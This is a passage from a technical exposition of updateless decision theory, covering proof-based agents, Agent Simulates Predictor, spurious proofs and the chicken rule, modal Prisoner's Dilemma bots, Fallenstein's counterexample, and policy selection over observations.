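The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. If it had proved that action 1 leads to 10, it would have taken action 1, which would require PA+K to prove the falsehood that it takes action 2. But PA+K doesn't prove that the agent takes action 2, because at level K the agent still takes action 1. So the predictor misses a true fact about an agent with weaker axioms.

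Swapping the 10 and the 0 refutes the other half. Action 1 now yields 10 unless PA+K proves that the agent takes action 2. To show that action 1 yields 10, the agent would have to rule out that PA+K proves something false about it, and its own theories are too weak for that. It therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, while an agent that always takes action 1 gets 10.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Every proof search in the modal examples is unlimited. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem Gary Drescher described, the agent loses because it has far more computing power than the predictor.

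The predictor cannot run the agent to the end, so it analyses the agent's code. It reasons that the agent is powerful enough to work out the prediction and will then treat the contents of the second box as settled, so two-boxing will look 1,000 better whatever that box contains. The predictor therefore expects two-boxing and leaves the second box empty. The agent works this out, takes both boxes and gets 1,000. A much simpler agent that just returns "one-box" gets the million.

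Slepnev gave a formal model in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares that kind of case with one in which UDT succeeds. Each side can have either strong axioms or more computing power. A side with strong axioms uses the set theory ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. A side with more computing power has a halting oracle and can search all proofs, while the other side can search only proofs up to some length N.

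The two cases rest on one lemma. Take a program that returns 1 or 2 and that ZFC can quickly prove halts within a known number of steps. Then ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. One direction holds because ZFC knows that PA is sound. The other holds because PA can prove what any halting program returns by writing out its run step by step. (A commenter pointed out that such a proof takes more symbols than the post allows for. This does no harm, because the side that uses PA has no length limit.)

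**The agent has the stronger axioms.** The agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, looking for the highest payoff first, and the predictor searches all PA proofs. By the lemma, the agent can prove that if it one-boxes, then PA proves that it one-boxes. In that case the predictor finds the proof and fills the box, so the agent can prove that one-boxing earns 1,000,000.

The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff. If it proved that two-boxing earns 1,001,000, it would two-box, PA would prove that it two-boxes, and the box would be empty, contrary to what it had proved. The agent therefore one-boxes and gets the million.

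**The predictor has the stronger axioms.** The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs. Because the predictor's search is finite, the prediction can be proved in PA. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing earns 1,001,000 and two-boxes. If it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing earns 1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and also two-boxes. All of this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

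The contrast does not depend on the length limit. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the limit. One side replaces unlimited search in PA with search in PA+Π₁, which adds to PA every true statement that all numbers have some mechanically checkable property, such as the statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. Searching for proofs in PA+Π₁ requires a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that themselves have a halting oracle. The other side uses ZFC with an ordinary halting oracle.

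The lemma also holds for PA+Π₁, which proves every true Boolean combination of Π₁ statements. The true Π₁ statements are axioms, and the negation of a false one follows from a counterexample, which PA can check. ZFC proves this, and it also proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. The statement that the agent takes a given action is such a combination, because the action depends on which of the agent's searches find a proof.

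| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | two-box | 1,000 |
| all ZFC proofs | all PA+Π₁ proofs | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| all PA+Π₁ proofs | all ZFC proofs | two-box | 1,000 |

In the first and third rows, the agent knows that the predictor will be right but cannot calculate the prediction separately. In the other two rows, it can calculate the prediction but has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

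Extensionality fails in all four rows, because the predictor searches for a proof and leaves the box empty if it finds none. For example, in the second row, a one-boxer whose choice takes more than N symbols to prove in ZFC gets nothing. The failure in Agent Simulates Predictor arises because the agent proves a fact about the predictor that makes the prediction look independent of its choice, whereas in LaVictoire's universes it arose because the agent could not prove enough about itself.

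A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* pointed out that the losing agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right for that agent. The commenter still found the result worrying, because the agent's theory proves that one-boxing would earn 0 but not that it would earn 1,000,000. If the implication about one-boxing were merely spurious, one would expect the theory to prove both or neither.

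### Proposed repairs

Some proposals would make the agent stop thinking in time. Slepnev acknowledged that existing formalizations of UDT cannot do this. A commenter suggested that proofs might use their own length as a premise. The agent and the predictor could then both prove that a decision based on a very long proof earns at most 1,000, and the agent would prefer a short proof that one-boxing earns a million. In another version, the agent finds the long proof but ignores it. Either version would require a new decision rule, because UDT as formalized acts on the first proof its search reaches, even if it can also prove that acting on such proofs earns less.

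Another suggestion is to have the predictor search only for a proof, of length at most N, that the agent one-boxes, and fill the box if it finds one. UDT still two-boxes, for the same reason as before. To get the million, the agent would also have to limit itself to a one-sided search, which amounts to replacing UDT with an agent made for this problem.

A probabilistic agent could believe that the predictor's axioms are consistent without proving it. This addresses the gap the commenter identified but introduces a new one, because the agent may think the axioms are probably consistent and still treat its own one-boxing as evidence that they are not. One person who proposed such an agent acknowledged having no proof that it one-boxes.

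*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy before it gains the harmful knowledge. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The agent takes the inductor's beliefs from an early stage, selects the policy that looks best according to them, and keeps to it after calculating more. If the stage is early enough, the agent has not yet derived the prediction, and one-boxing can still look like evidence that the box is full.

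This extends UDT's treatment of observations to mathematical facts, whereas the proof-searching versions use everything they have proved. The stage is hard to choose because very early beliefs are chaotic and late ones already contain the prediction. Demski's post leaves open whether there is a principled way to avoid both problems, and a commenter proposed starting from the beliefs of an even earlier stage.

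### Proof searches with a length limit

Limits on proof length do not by themselves stop an agent from reasoning about itself. Slepnev, under his forum name Cousin it, had studied a small example in *AI cooperation in practice*. The program searches all proofs up to a maximum length for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then 3, and it returns 0 if every search fails. Slepnev argued that it returns 1.

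With no limit on proof length, this follows from Löb's theorem. Let p mean that the program returns 1. PA proves □p → p, because a proof of p would make the program return 1, and so PA proves p. With a maximum length n, the proof of p must fit within n symbols. The number n appears in the proof, but writing it takes only about as many symbols as it has digits. The proof's length therefore grows far more slowly than n, and the program finds the proof if n is large enough.

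*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) turned this kind of argument into a general theorem. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) for each number k, and a limit on proof length that grows quickly enough with k. If the theory proves, for all large k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit, then the theory proves p(k) for all large k. Critch used this to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate on the basis of proofs about each other.

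The bounded optimality result that preceded the modal theorem is harder to find. Fallenstein promised a separate post on it, but a list of the forum's work on UDT up to March 2015 includes no post with the proof.

For the modal proof to carry over to a bounded agent, the agent must find the derivation that the best action leads to the best outcome within its limit on proof length. For a fixed problem, the length of this derivation should grow slowly as the limit increases, so a large enough limit ought to suffice. The other half of the proof relies on soundness, so the limit doesn't affect it. A bounded theorem would still not cover Agent Simulates Predictor, because it too would assume extensionality.

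### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

According to *A primer on provability logic*, the framework of modal agents was developed for the Prisoner's Dilemma before Slepnev applied it to UDT. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied players that are programs and can read each other's source code.

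Their simplest reasoning program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, their equations are

F ↔ □G and G ↔ □F.

As with the single equation p ↔ □p, both formulas are true at every level, so both programs cooperate. The two programs need not have the same source code, because PA only has to prove how each of them behaves.

From one player's point of view, the opponent is part of the universe. For an agent facing FairBot, the universe contains □a₁, where a₁ means that the agent cooperates. This is the same problem as Newcomb's problem with the strict predictor, with cooperating in place of one-boxing and FairBot's cooperation in place of a full box. Two agents that both cooperate can therefore get different outcomes. FairBot cooperates with an agent that always cooperates, but defects against one that cooperates only if PA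 is consistent.

The table for the strict predictor also applies to modal UDT. In plain PA, UDT cooperates with FairBot, but PA does not prove this, so FairBot defects. UDT gets the worst of the four outcomes, although a program that always cooperates would get the second-best.

An agent's outcome against PrudentBot, another program in the same paper, depends on what is provable about the agent's action in a different game as well as in the current one. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. This condition uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against a constant defector only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

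In games of pure conflict, the modal setting can lack an equilibrium. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. If ordinary players each toss a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy. Modal agents cannot randomize, but a player may choose at random which modal agent to send.

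This does not help, because for any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. There are only countably many modal agents, so any probability distribution over them puts probability as close to 1 as we like on some finite set. The opponent can send an agent that beats every agent in that set. The opponent can therefore win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 against any mixture, so the game has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating).

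## Results about what the same agent would have obtained

The optimality theorem for modal UDT compares the agent with other agents on the same problem. One can also ask what the same agent would have obtained by acting differently. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein calls the first a physical counterfactual and the second a logical counterfactual. Physical counterfactuals are easier to analyse, but Fallenstein thought that logical counterfactuals are the ones we seem to care about. On the first morning of Easwaran's visit to MIRI, the group discussed both and chose physical counterfactuals because they looked easier. The first version of the optimality theorem followed very quickly.

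The two benchmarks lead to different conclusions about evil problems, which give the best outcome to any agent whose action differs from UDT's. Such an agent would have done better than UDT. But UDT made no mistake when judged by what it would have obtained by acting differently, because the action that the problem uses for comparison would have changed too, and UDT would still have received the second-best outcome.

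The logical benchmark is harder to define because a deterministic program returns only one output. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls a counterfactual "counterpossible" if its premise is logically impossible. Proof-based agents replace "if I took action a, I would get u" with a provable implication, and such implications can have spurious proofs.

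### Spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem

In a universe with no predictor and no hidden information, one action yields utility 5 and the other yields 10. An agent that looks for a provable utility for each action and then takes the action with the higher one may still take the action that yields 5.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives this from Löb's theorem. Let F mean that the agent takes the 5 and T that it takes the 10. The agent evaluates F by first looking for a proof that F yields 5, and evaluates T by first looking for a proof that T yields 0. For each action, it keeps the first value for which it finds a proof. Suppose PA can verify this search order.

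1. From the universe's code, PA proves that F leads to 5.
2. If PA proves F, it also proves ¬T, and therefore that T leads to 0.
3. The agent then finds the proof for 0 before it looks for one for 10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, it proves F.

Every proof here is valid, including the spurious proof that taking the 10 leads to 0. The third step requires both that a spurious proof exists and that PA proves the agent will find it first. Without the second requirement, the same argument would show that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

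The fault can also come from whatever supplies the proofs. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the statement that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. The separate program searches for a proof of X and passes it to the agent. If X has a proof, the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X, and the agent gets 5.

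Such a program can arise by accident. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof that 10 is available must follow the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason.

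### The chicken rule

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* avoids the trap by following the chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent immediately takes that action. Nesov, who worked out the rule in April 2011, stated it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The next table compares this agent with Benson-Tilsen's on the 5-and-10 problem.

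| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chicken rule, search order as above | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chicken rule, applied to the 5 first | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent without the rule never takes the 10 at any level, so nothing contradicts "taking the 10 leads to 0". The agent with the rule takes the 5 at level 0, where PA proves everything. At level 1, nothing has yet refuted "the agent does not take the 10", so the agent takes the 10. From level 2 on, the agent has taken each action at some lower level and received its true payoff, so it can compare 5 with 10.

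As in Newcomb's problem, the rule guarantees that PA refutes none of the actions, provided that PA proves only truths. But the rule also means that the agent learns about some actions only from levels at which it takes them *because* PA seems to prove that it doesn't. In the 5-and-10 problem this does no harm, since the payoffs are the same at every level.

Readers of Slepnev's post suggested other ways to exclude spurious implications. One reader suggested discarding an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise. Slepnev answered that altering the formal system to make some proofs longer can bring back the Löbian trap. Another reader proposed replacing the agent, with a small probability, by one that acts at random, so that every action has a positive probability. Slepnev objected that copies of the agent would then need correlated randomness, which is unrealistic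 in problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Slepnev claimed only that his agent is optimal relative to its formal system, meaning that it takes whatever action the system proves to be best, if there is one. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule not entirely satisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

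### Fully and sufficiently informative problems

Fallenstein turned provable implications into a test that an outside observer can apply to any agent. Let A be the formulas for the agent's action and U those for the outcome. Action i *leads to* rank j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. For each action there are three possibilities:

- PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for exactly one j. The action leads to rank j.
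- PA proves ¬Aᵢ, and therefore Aᵢ → Uⱼ for every j. Fallenstein's phrase for this is "not enough counterfactuals".
- PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for no j. The counterfactuals are ambiguous.

An action leads to rank j if the agent takes it at one or more levels and gets rank j at every level where it does. If the agent does not take the action at any level, there are not enough counterfactuals. If the action yields different ranks at different levels, the counterfactuals are ambiguous.

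Fallenstein saw it as an advantage that two of the three cases give no answer. Soares had considered an agent with three actions that always takes the third, so its formulas are ⊥, ⊥ and ⊤. Suppose one outcome of the universe is the formula ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). Fallenstein's test gives no answer to what would have happened if the agent had taken the first action, and there is no good answer, because the formula does not show which of its symbols stand for calls to the agent and which belong to the universe.

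A pair of agent and universe is *fully informative* if every action leads to some rank. The agent is then optimal by its own counterfactuals if no action leads to a better rank than the action it takes. Modal UDT in plain PA always meets this standard in the fully informative case:

1. Let j be the best rank to which any action leads, and let action i lead to it.
2. Suppose the search finds a proof of Aₖ → Uᵣ for some r better than j. Full informativeness rules out a proof of ¬Aₖ, so action k leads to rank r. This contradicts the choice of j.
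3. The search reaches the proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ unless it has already stopped at another action for rank j.
4. UDT therefore takes an action that leads to rank j. Since PA proves only truths, UDT gets rank j.

Full informativeness is slightly too strict, because modal UDT has no separate chicken rule. If the 10 is action 1 in the 5-and-10 problem, the first search finds a tautology and UDT takes the 10 at every level. PA then proves that UDT does not take the 5, so there are not enough counterfactuals about the 5 for full informativeness, even though nothing has gone wrong.

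Fallenstein therefore calls a pair *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if PA proves Aᵢ → U₁ for some action i. In the second case, the agent counts as optimal if it gets rank 1. The agent does get rank 1, because its search stops in the first round at some action k for which PA proves Aₖ → U₁. It takes action k, and U₁ is then true because PA is sound.

The following table applies the test to modal UDT in plain PA on this problem and on problems from earlier sections.

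| Problem | Action 1 | Action 2 | Informative | UDT's rank | Best rank for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10, the 5 as action 1 | leads to rank 2 | leads to rank 1 | fully | 1 | 1 |
| 5-and-10, the 10 as action 1 | leads to rank 1 | not enough counterfactuals | sufficiently | 1 | 1 |
| UDT's own evil problem | leads to rank 2 | leads to rank 2 | fully | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 is best if PA is consistent, otherwise action 2 | ambiguous | leads to rank 2 | no | 2 | 1 |
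| Rank 1 only if PA proves that the agent takes action 2 | ambiguous | leads to rank 2 | no | 2 | 1 |

The evil problem is the only row where UDT passes its own test and another agent does better. In the last two rows the test reports ambiguity, which warns us not to expect a good result. (Fallenstein described the problem about the consistency of PA as one where UDT can prove nothing about either action. Evaluating it by levels shows that UDT can prove that action 2 leads to rank 2, but action 1 is ambiguous all the same.)

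Fallenstein called this optimality result "rather trivial". It is close to a restatement of the algorithm, because UDT's choice is judged by the same implications that UDT uses to choose. The result does not establish whether those implications describe what would really have happened.

### Why an optimal agent needs the chicken rule

The trap in the 5-and-10 problem depended on an unlucky search order, so a better order might avoid it. Benson-Tilsen worked out which orders succeed. For each action, his agent goes through a list of possible utilities and keeps the first one it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest kept utility. He assumes that the universe is extensional (he says "behavioral") and that PA proves the true consequence of each action.

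For each action, the agent keeps either the true utility or the first entry on the list. If PA proves any false utility for an action, it proves two incompatible utilities, so it refutes the action and proves every utility for it, including the first on the list. At level 0, the agent compares only these first entries. Once it has taken an action at some level, it uses that action's true utility at all higher levels.

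Suppose that both lists begin with 7 and that ties go to action 1.

| True payoffs of actions 1 and 2 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | action 1 (7 against 7) | action 2 (5 against 7) | action 2 (5 against 10) | 10 |
| 8 and 10 | action 1 (7 against 7) | action 1 (8 against 7) | action 1 (8 against 7) | 8 |

With payoffs of 8 and 10, the agent never takes action 2, so the spurious value 7 stays in place. A list guarantees the best payoff in every such universe only if it begins at or above the highest possible utility. If there is no highest utility, the list can begin with a formal symbol ∞ that counts as larger than any number. An action that PA refuted would then keep the value ∞ and the agent would take it, contrary to what PA had proved, so beginning with ∞ is another form of the chicken rule. Modal UDT satisfies the condition because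 it begins with rank 1 for every action.

Benson-Tilsen later extended the argument to agents that need not follow a list. The agent can be any algorithm whose only information about the universe comes from queries about whether PA proves "if the agent takes action a, the utility is u", for any a and u. It must halt for every consistent pattern of answers. The universe must be *transparent*, which he now defines to mean only that for every action a, PA proves this implication for some utility u.

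Transparency limits the answers that the agent can receive about an action. Either PA proves exactly one utility, or it proves two and therefore all of them. Without transparency there would be a third possibility, that PA proves none. Since only two patterns remain for each action, a finite table describes the agent's behaviour, and PA can verify that some row of the table applies. Benson-Tilsen's proof uses this fact inside PA, together with Löb's theorem, to calculate which action the agent takes. When the agent needs to consider only finitely many utilities, the levels give the same result more directly:

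1. At level 0, PA proves every utility for every action. The agent takes some action, a₀.
2. At level 1, the agent sees the true utility of a₀ and still every utility for the other actions. It takes some action, a₁, and so on.
3. When the agent repeats an action, it has gained no information since the previous level. It gets the same answers at the next level and keeps taking that action from then on.

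Suppose an agent is optimal in every universe that simply looks up the chosen action's utility in a table, but in one of these universes it begins to repeat itself before it has taken action b. Nothing it did depended on b's utility. If the table is changed so that b has a higher utility than every other action, the agent behaves exactly as before and misses the highest utility, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every such universe.

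So an optimal agent takes every action once before it repeats any. As the chicken rule prescribes, it takes each untried action even though PA, at that level, proves every utility for that action. Once it has tried them all, it must choose the action with the highest provable utility. The order in which it applies the chicken rule may depend only on the utilities of the actions it has already tried.

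The argument requires that there be no highest possible utility, because otherwise b could not always yield more utility. If there is one, an agent can stop once it has found it, as modal UDT does when action 1 is the one that yields 10. Benson-Tilsen also left open whether an agent that fails to halt on answers it never actually receives could be optimal without the rule.

Transparency is closely related to Fallenstein's conditions, but it requires at least one provable utility for each action, whereas full informativeness requires exactly one. For modal UDT, a transparent universe is always sufficiently informative. If PA proves Aᵢ → U₁ for some i, sufficient informativeness follows immediately. Otherwise, PA refutes no action, because a proof of ¬Aᵢ would yield a proof of Aᵢ → U₁, so each action has exactly one provable rank.

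Universes with several agents are often not transparent, because one agent's proof searches affect another's payoff. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents of Slepnev's kind. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other 0. Suppose the agents differ at most in the order in which they apply the chicken rule to the two actions.

| Order of the chicken rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
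|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both begin with defection | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| Ann begins with defection, Bob with cooperation | Ann defects, Bob cooperates | Ann cooperates, Bob defects | both defect | both give up |

With identical orders, cooperation always yields 3 and defection always yields 1, so the agents cooperate. With different orders, defection yields Ann 5 at level 0 and 1 at level 2, so from level 3 on she cannot prove any utility for it. The same happens to Bob, and both reach the step at which Slepnev's algorithm gives up, although the order of the rule seems irrelevant.

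### Fallenstein's counterexample

Fallenstein then found a problem that is fully informative and on which UDT still seems to choose wrongly. It modifies the 5-and-10 problem by adding a penalty that no agent ever pays. Action 2 always gives rank 2. Action 1 gives rank 1, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives rank 3:

P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁, P₂(a) = a₂ and P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

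If PA proves that an agent does not take action 1, the agent does not take it. So every agent that takes action 1 gets rank 1. Modal UDT in plain PA takes action 2:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search to succeed | A₁ → U₁ | A₂ → U₁ | A₂ → U₂ |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank obtained | 3 | 2 | 2 |

At level 0, the first search succeeds and UDT takes action 1, but □¬A₁ is also true, so the penalty applies. This refutes A₁ → U₁ at all higher levels. At level 1, nothing has yet refuted A₂ → U₁, so UDT takes action 2. From level 2 on, it finds the true implication A₂ → U₂. UDT never takes action 1 again, so its only evidence about that action comes from level 0.

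Fallenstein's own proof works inside GL and shows that A₁ → □¬A₁ is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive A₁ → □¬A₁ from the assumption □(A₁ → □¬A₁):

1. U₃ is A₁ ∧ □¬A₁, so the assumption gives □(A₁ → U₃).
2. Suppose A₁. Since A₂ → U₂ is a tautology, the search stops there at the latest. UDT can therefore have taken action 1 only because of a proof of A₁ → U₁ or of A₁ → U₂.
3. Ranks 1, 2 and 3 exclude one another. Either of those proofs, combined with the proof of A₁ → U₃, gives a proof of ¬A₁. So □¬A₁ holds.

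PA therefore proves A₁ → U₃. It also follows that UDT takes action 2, because if UDT took action 1, PA would prove the falsehood that it does not.

The pair is fully informative. PA proves A₁ → U₃ and A₂ → U₂, and it refutes neither action, because UDT takes action 1 at level 0 and action 2 above it. Action 1 leads to rank 3, action 2 leads to rank 2, and UDT passes its own test. The universe is also transparent, so the chicken rule offers no protection. The rule in fact causes the problem, because UDT takes action 1 only at levels where PA seems to prove that it does not, and the penalty applies at exactly those levels.

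This failure is more serious than the failure on an evil problem, where UDT would plausibly have been punished whatever it did. Intuitively, UDT would have received rank 1 here if it had taken action 1, but the formal test unambiguously gives a different answer.

A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposed a more generous definition, under which action i leads to rank j if some true axiom φ implies Aᵢ → Uⱼ without implying ¬Aᵢ. Fallenstein replied that axioms of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ should suffice. With these axioms, the definition gives a better result on the problem about the consistency of PA. In that problem, UDT gets rank 2 from action 1 at level 0 and rank 1 at level 2, and the axiom ¬□⊥ rules out level 0. The definition does not help with the counterexample, because UDT takes action 1 only at level 0 there, so any axiom that rules out level 0 also implies ¬A₁.

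### Extensional for every agent, but not provably

Fallenstein suspected that the problem is not provably extensional but had not tried to prove it. The problem is extensional in arithmetic, since no agent incurs the penalty. But the argument for this assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot use as a general principle in its own proofs.

GL does not prove extensionality. A counterexample has two levels and two agents. One agent always takes action 1, and the other takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if not.

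| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | action 1, rank 3 | action 1, rank 1 | action 1, rank 1 |
| Takes action 1 if PA is consistent | action 2, rank 2 | action 1, rank 3 | action 1, rank 1 |

At level 1 both agents take action 1 but get different ranks. The agent that depends on consistency took action 2 at level 0, so □¬a₁ is true for it at level 1 and the penalty applies. The extensionality formula fails at this level, so it is not a theorem of GL. The difference disappears from level 2 on.

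In earlier examples of this gap, the problem explicitly included the formula □□⊥. In Fallenstein's problem, the gap comes from an ordinary-looking rule about what PA proves of the agent. Although the rule never changes any agent's result in arithmetic, it affects what modal UDT can prove about its own result.

The optimality theorem therefore gives no guarantee here. Modal UDT can still win. With the extra axiom ¬□⊥, it ignores level 0 when it looks for proofs:

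| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search to succeed | A₁ → U₁ | A₁ → U₁ | A₁ → U₁ |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank obtained | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This agent finds a short proof. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, every search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. So a proof of ¬A₁ in PA would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which by the second incompleteness theorem exists only if PA is inconsistent. PA + ¬□⊥ therefore proves that there is no proof of ¬A₁, and hence that the penalty does not apply and action 1 leads to rank 1.

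As in the earlier example with □□⊥, an optimal version of UDT exists although extensionality is not provable. (For the agent with the axiom ¬□⊥ there is a corresponding problem, whose penalty depends on what PA + ¬□⊥ proves. On that problem this agent also takes action 2.)

The success depends on the order in which the agent searches the actions, which the theorem would have made irrelevant. The proof starts from the fact that the agent takes the better action if PA is inconsistent, and this is true only because that action comes first in the search. If we number the safe action 1 and the better action 2, UDT with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ takes the safe action at levels 0 to n. At level n + 1 it takes the better action and incurs the penalty, because it has never taken that action before. At every higher level it takes the safe action, so no consistency axiom of this form helps.

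Another sound axiom, □□⊥ → □⊥, does help with this numbering. It is false at level 1 and true at every other level. UDT with this axiom takes the better action at level 1 and incurs the penalty there, but the axiom excludes that level from UDT's proofs. At level 2, UDT takes the better action again. By then ¬A₂ has a counterexample at level 1, so the penalty no longer applies, and UDT gets rank 1 from level 2 on. With the original numbering, the same axiom leaves UDT with rank 2. Each numbering therefore has a sound axiom that works, but the two axioms are different, and we cannot tell which to choose from the payoffs of the constant agents.

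### A penalty that does not depend on the agent

The counterexample combines two faults: the agent's implications give the wrong answer about an action it does not take, and extensionality is not provable. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a closely related universe that has only the first of them. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2 pays 5. In the modal language,

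P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥, P₂(a) = a₂ and P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □⊥.

This problem is provably extensional because all the variables are outside boxes, but that doesn't make the agent's own counterfactuals right. Modal UDT in plain PA behaves exactly as it does in Fallenstein's problem. It takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, so it proves that action 1 leads to rank 3 and takes action 2.

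It does guarantee that a strong enough axiom corrects the choice, whatever the numbering. Both problems give the better action rank 1 if PA is consistent, when a constant agent takes it, so the optimality theorem's recipe prescribes the axiom ¬□⊥ for both. The ranks that UDT obtains are:

| Condition for the penalty | UDT's axioms | Better action numbered first | Safe action numbered first |
|---|---|---|---|
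| PA proves that the agent avoids the better action | PA | 2 | 2 |
| PA proves that the agent avoids the better action | PA + ¬□⊥ | 1 | 2 |
| PA is inconsistent | PA | 2 | 1 |
| PA is inconsistent | PA + ¬□⊥ | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row gives the best outcome under both numberings. In that row, the agent can derive its own payoff from a constant agent's payoff, which the optimality proof requires.

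*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* also locates the step that makes the implication about action 1 misleading. The proof that action 1 pays 0 assumes that the agent takes action 1. This agent takes action 1 only if its proof search succeeds, so the search must have succeeded, which implies that PA is inconsistent. The argument is valid, but it reasons from an effect to its cause. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 wants to keep the facts of arithmetic fixed and follow only the effects of the action.

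In causal models based on Bayesian networks, the standard way to do this is to cut the links between the action and its causes, set the action by hand, and then work out the consequences. The post identifies no good counterpart for proofs, where any premise may be used to draw conclusions in any direction.

Proof length does not settle what the agent would have obtained either. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on agent foundations, had conjectured informally that a statement is a real counterfactual consequence of a premise if its proof from that premise is much shorter than any proof of its negation. Suppose the agent in this universe searches only proofs up to length n. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 0, with a proof whose length grows only logarithmically in n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by simulating the agent and showing that it takes action 2. But every proof that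 action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would have found a shorter one and taken action 1. The conjecture therefore favors the payoff of 0, which is intuitively wrong.

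## Problems in which observations matter

The proof-searching agents observed nothing before acting, so their policies were single actions. In many problems that motivated UDT, the agent learns something first, and its payoff may depend on what it would have done had it learned something else. These problems usually also involve chance. We can set provability aside at first and assume that the agent knows what each policy would yield.

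Let w range over finitely many possible worlds, let P(w) be the prior probability of w, and let u(w, π) be the utility in w of an agent with policy π. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(w) · u(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

Two assumptions make the best policy well defined. The first is that the prior does not depend on the policy, so a world may specify how a coin lands but not what a predictor expects of the agent. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, the contents of the second box are therefore computed as part of u. The second is that any two agents with the same policy get the same utility in every world. This is extensionality for policies instead of single actions. Without it, two agents with the same policy could have different expected utilities, and V would not be a function of π. With m actions and k observations there are mᵏ policies, so under both assumptions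 at least one policy maximizes V.

The formula also covers environments that respond to the policy at each step. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) defines an environment as a function that takes the policy and the history so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. This fits the formula if w lists in advance which observation would follow each history under each policy. The probabilities of these lists are then fixed, and u computes what happens.

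The optimality theorem for modal UDT extends to problems with observations if we treat each of the mᵏ policies as one action and rank the possible values of V. GL must prove that equal policies lead to equal outcomes in every world. Agents that follow one fixed policy then replace the constant agents in the proof, and a strong enough consistency axiom again decides the payoff table.

### When updating gives the same answer

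Most decision theory has no need of policies, because updating on an observation and then choosing the best action usually gives the same result. Two conditions guarantee this:

1. The policy does not affect observations. Each world w fixes an observation o(w).
2. The payoff in w depends only on w and on the action taken on the observation made there. So u(w, π) = v(w, π(o(w))) for some function v.

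Under these conditions, a policy is best exactly when, for every observation of positive probability, it prescribes an action with the highest expected utility after updating on that observation. The proof rearranges the sum:

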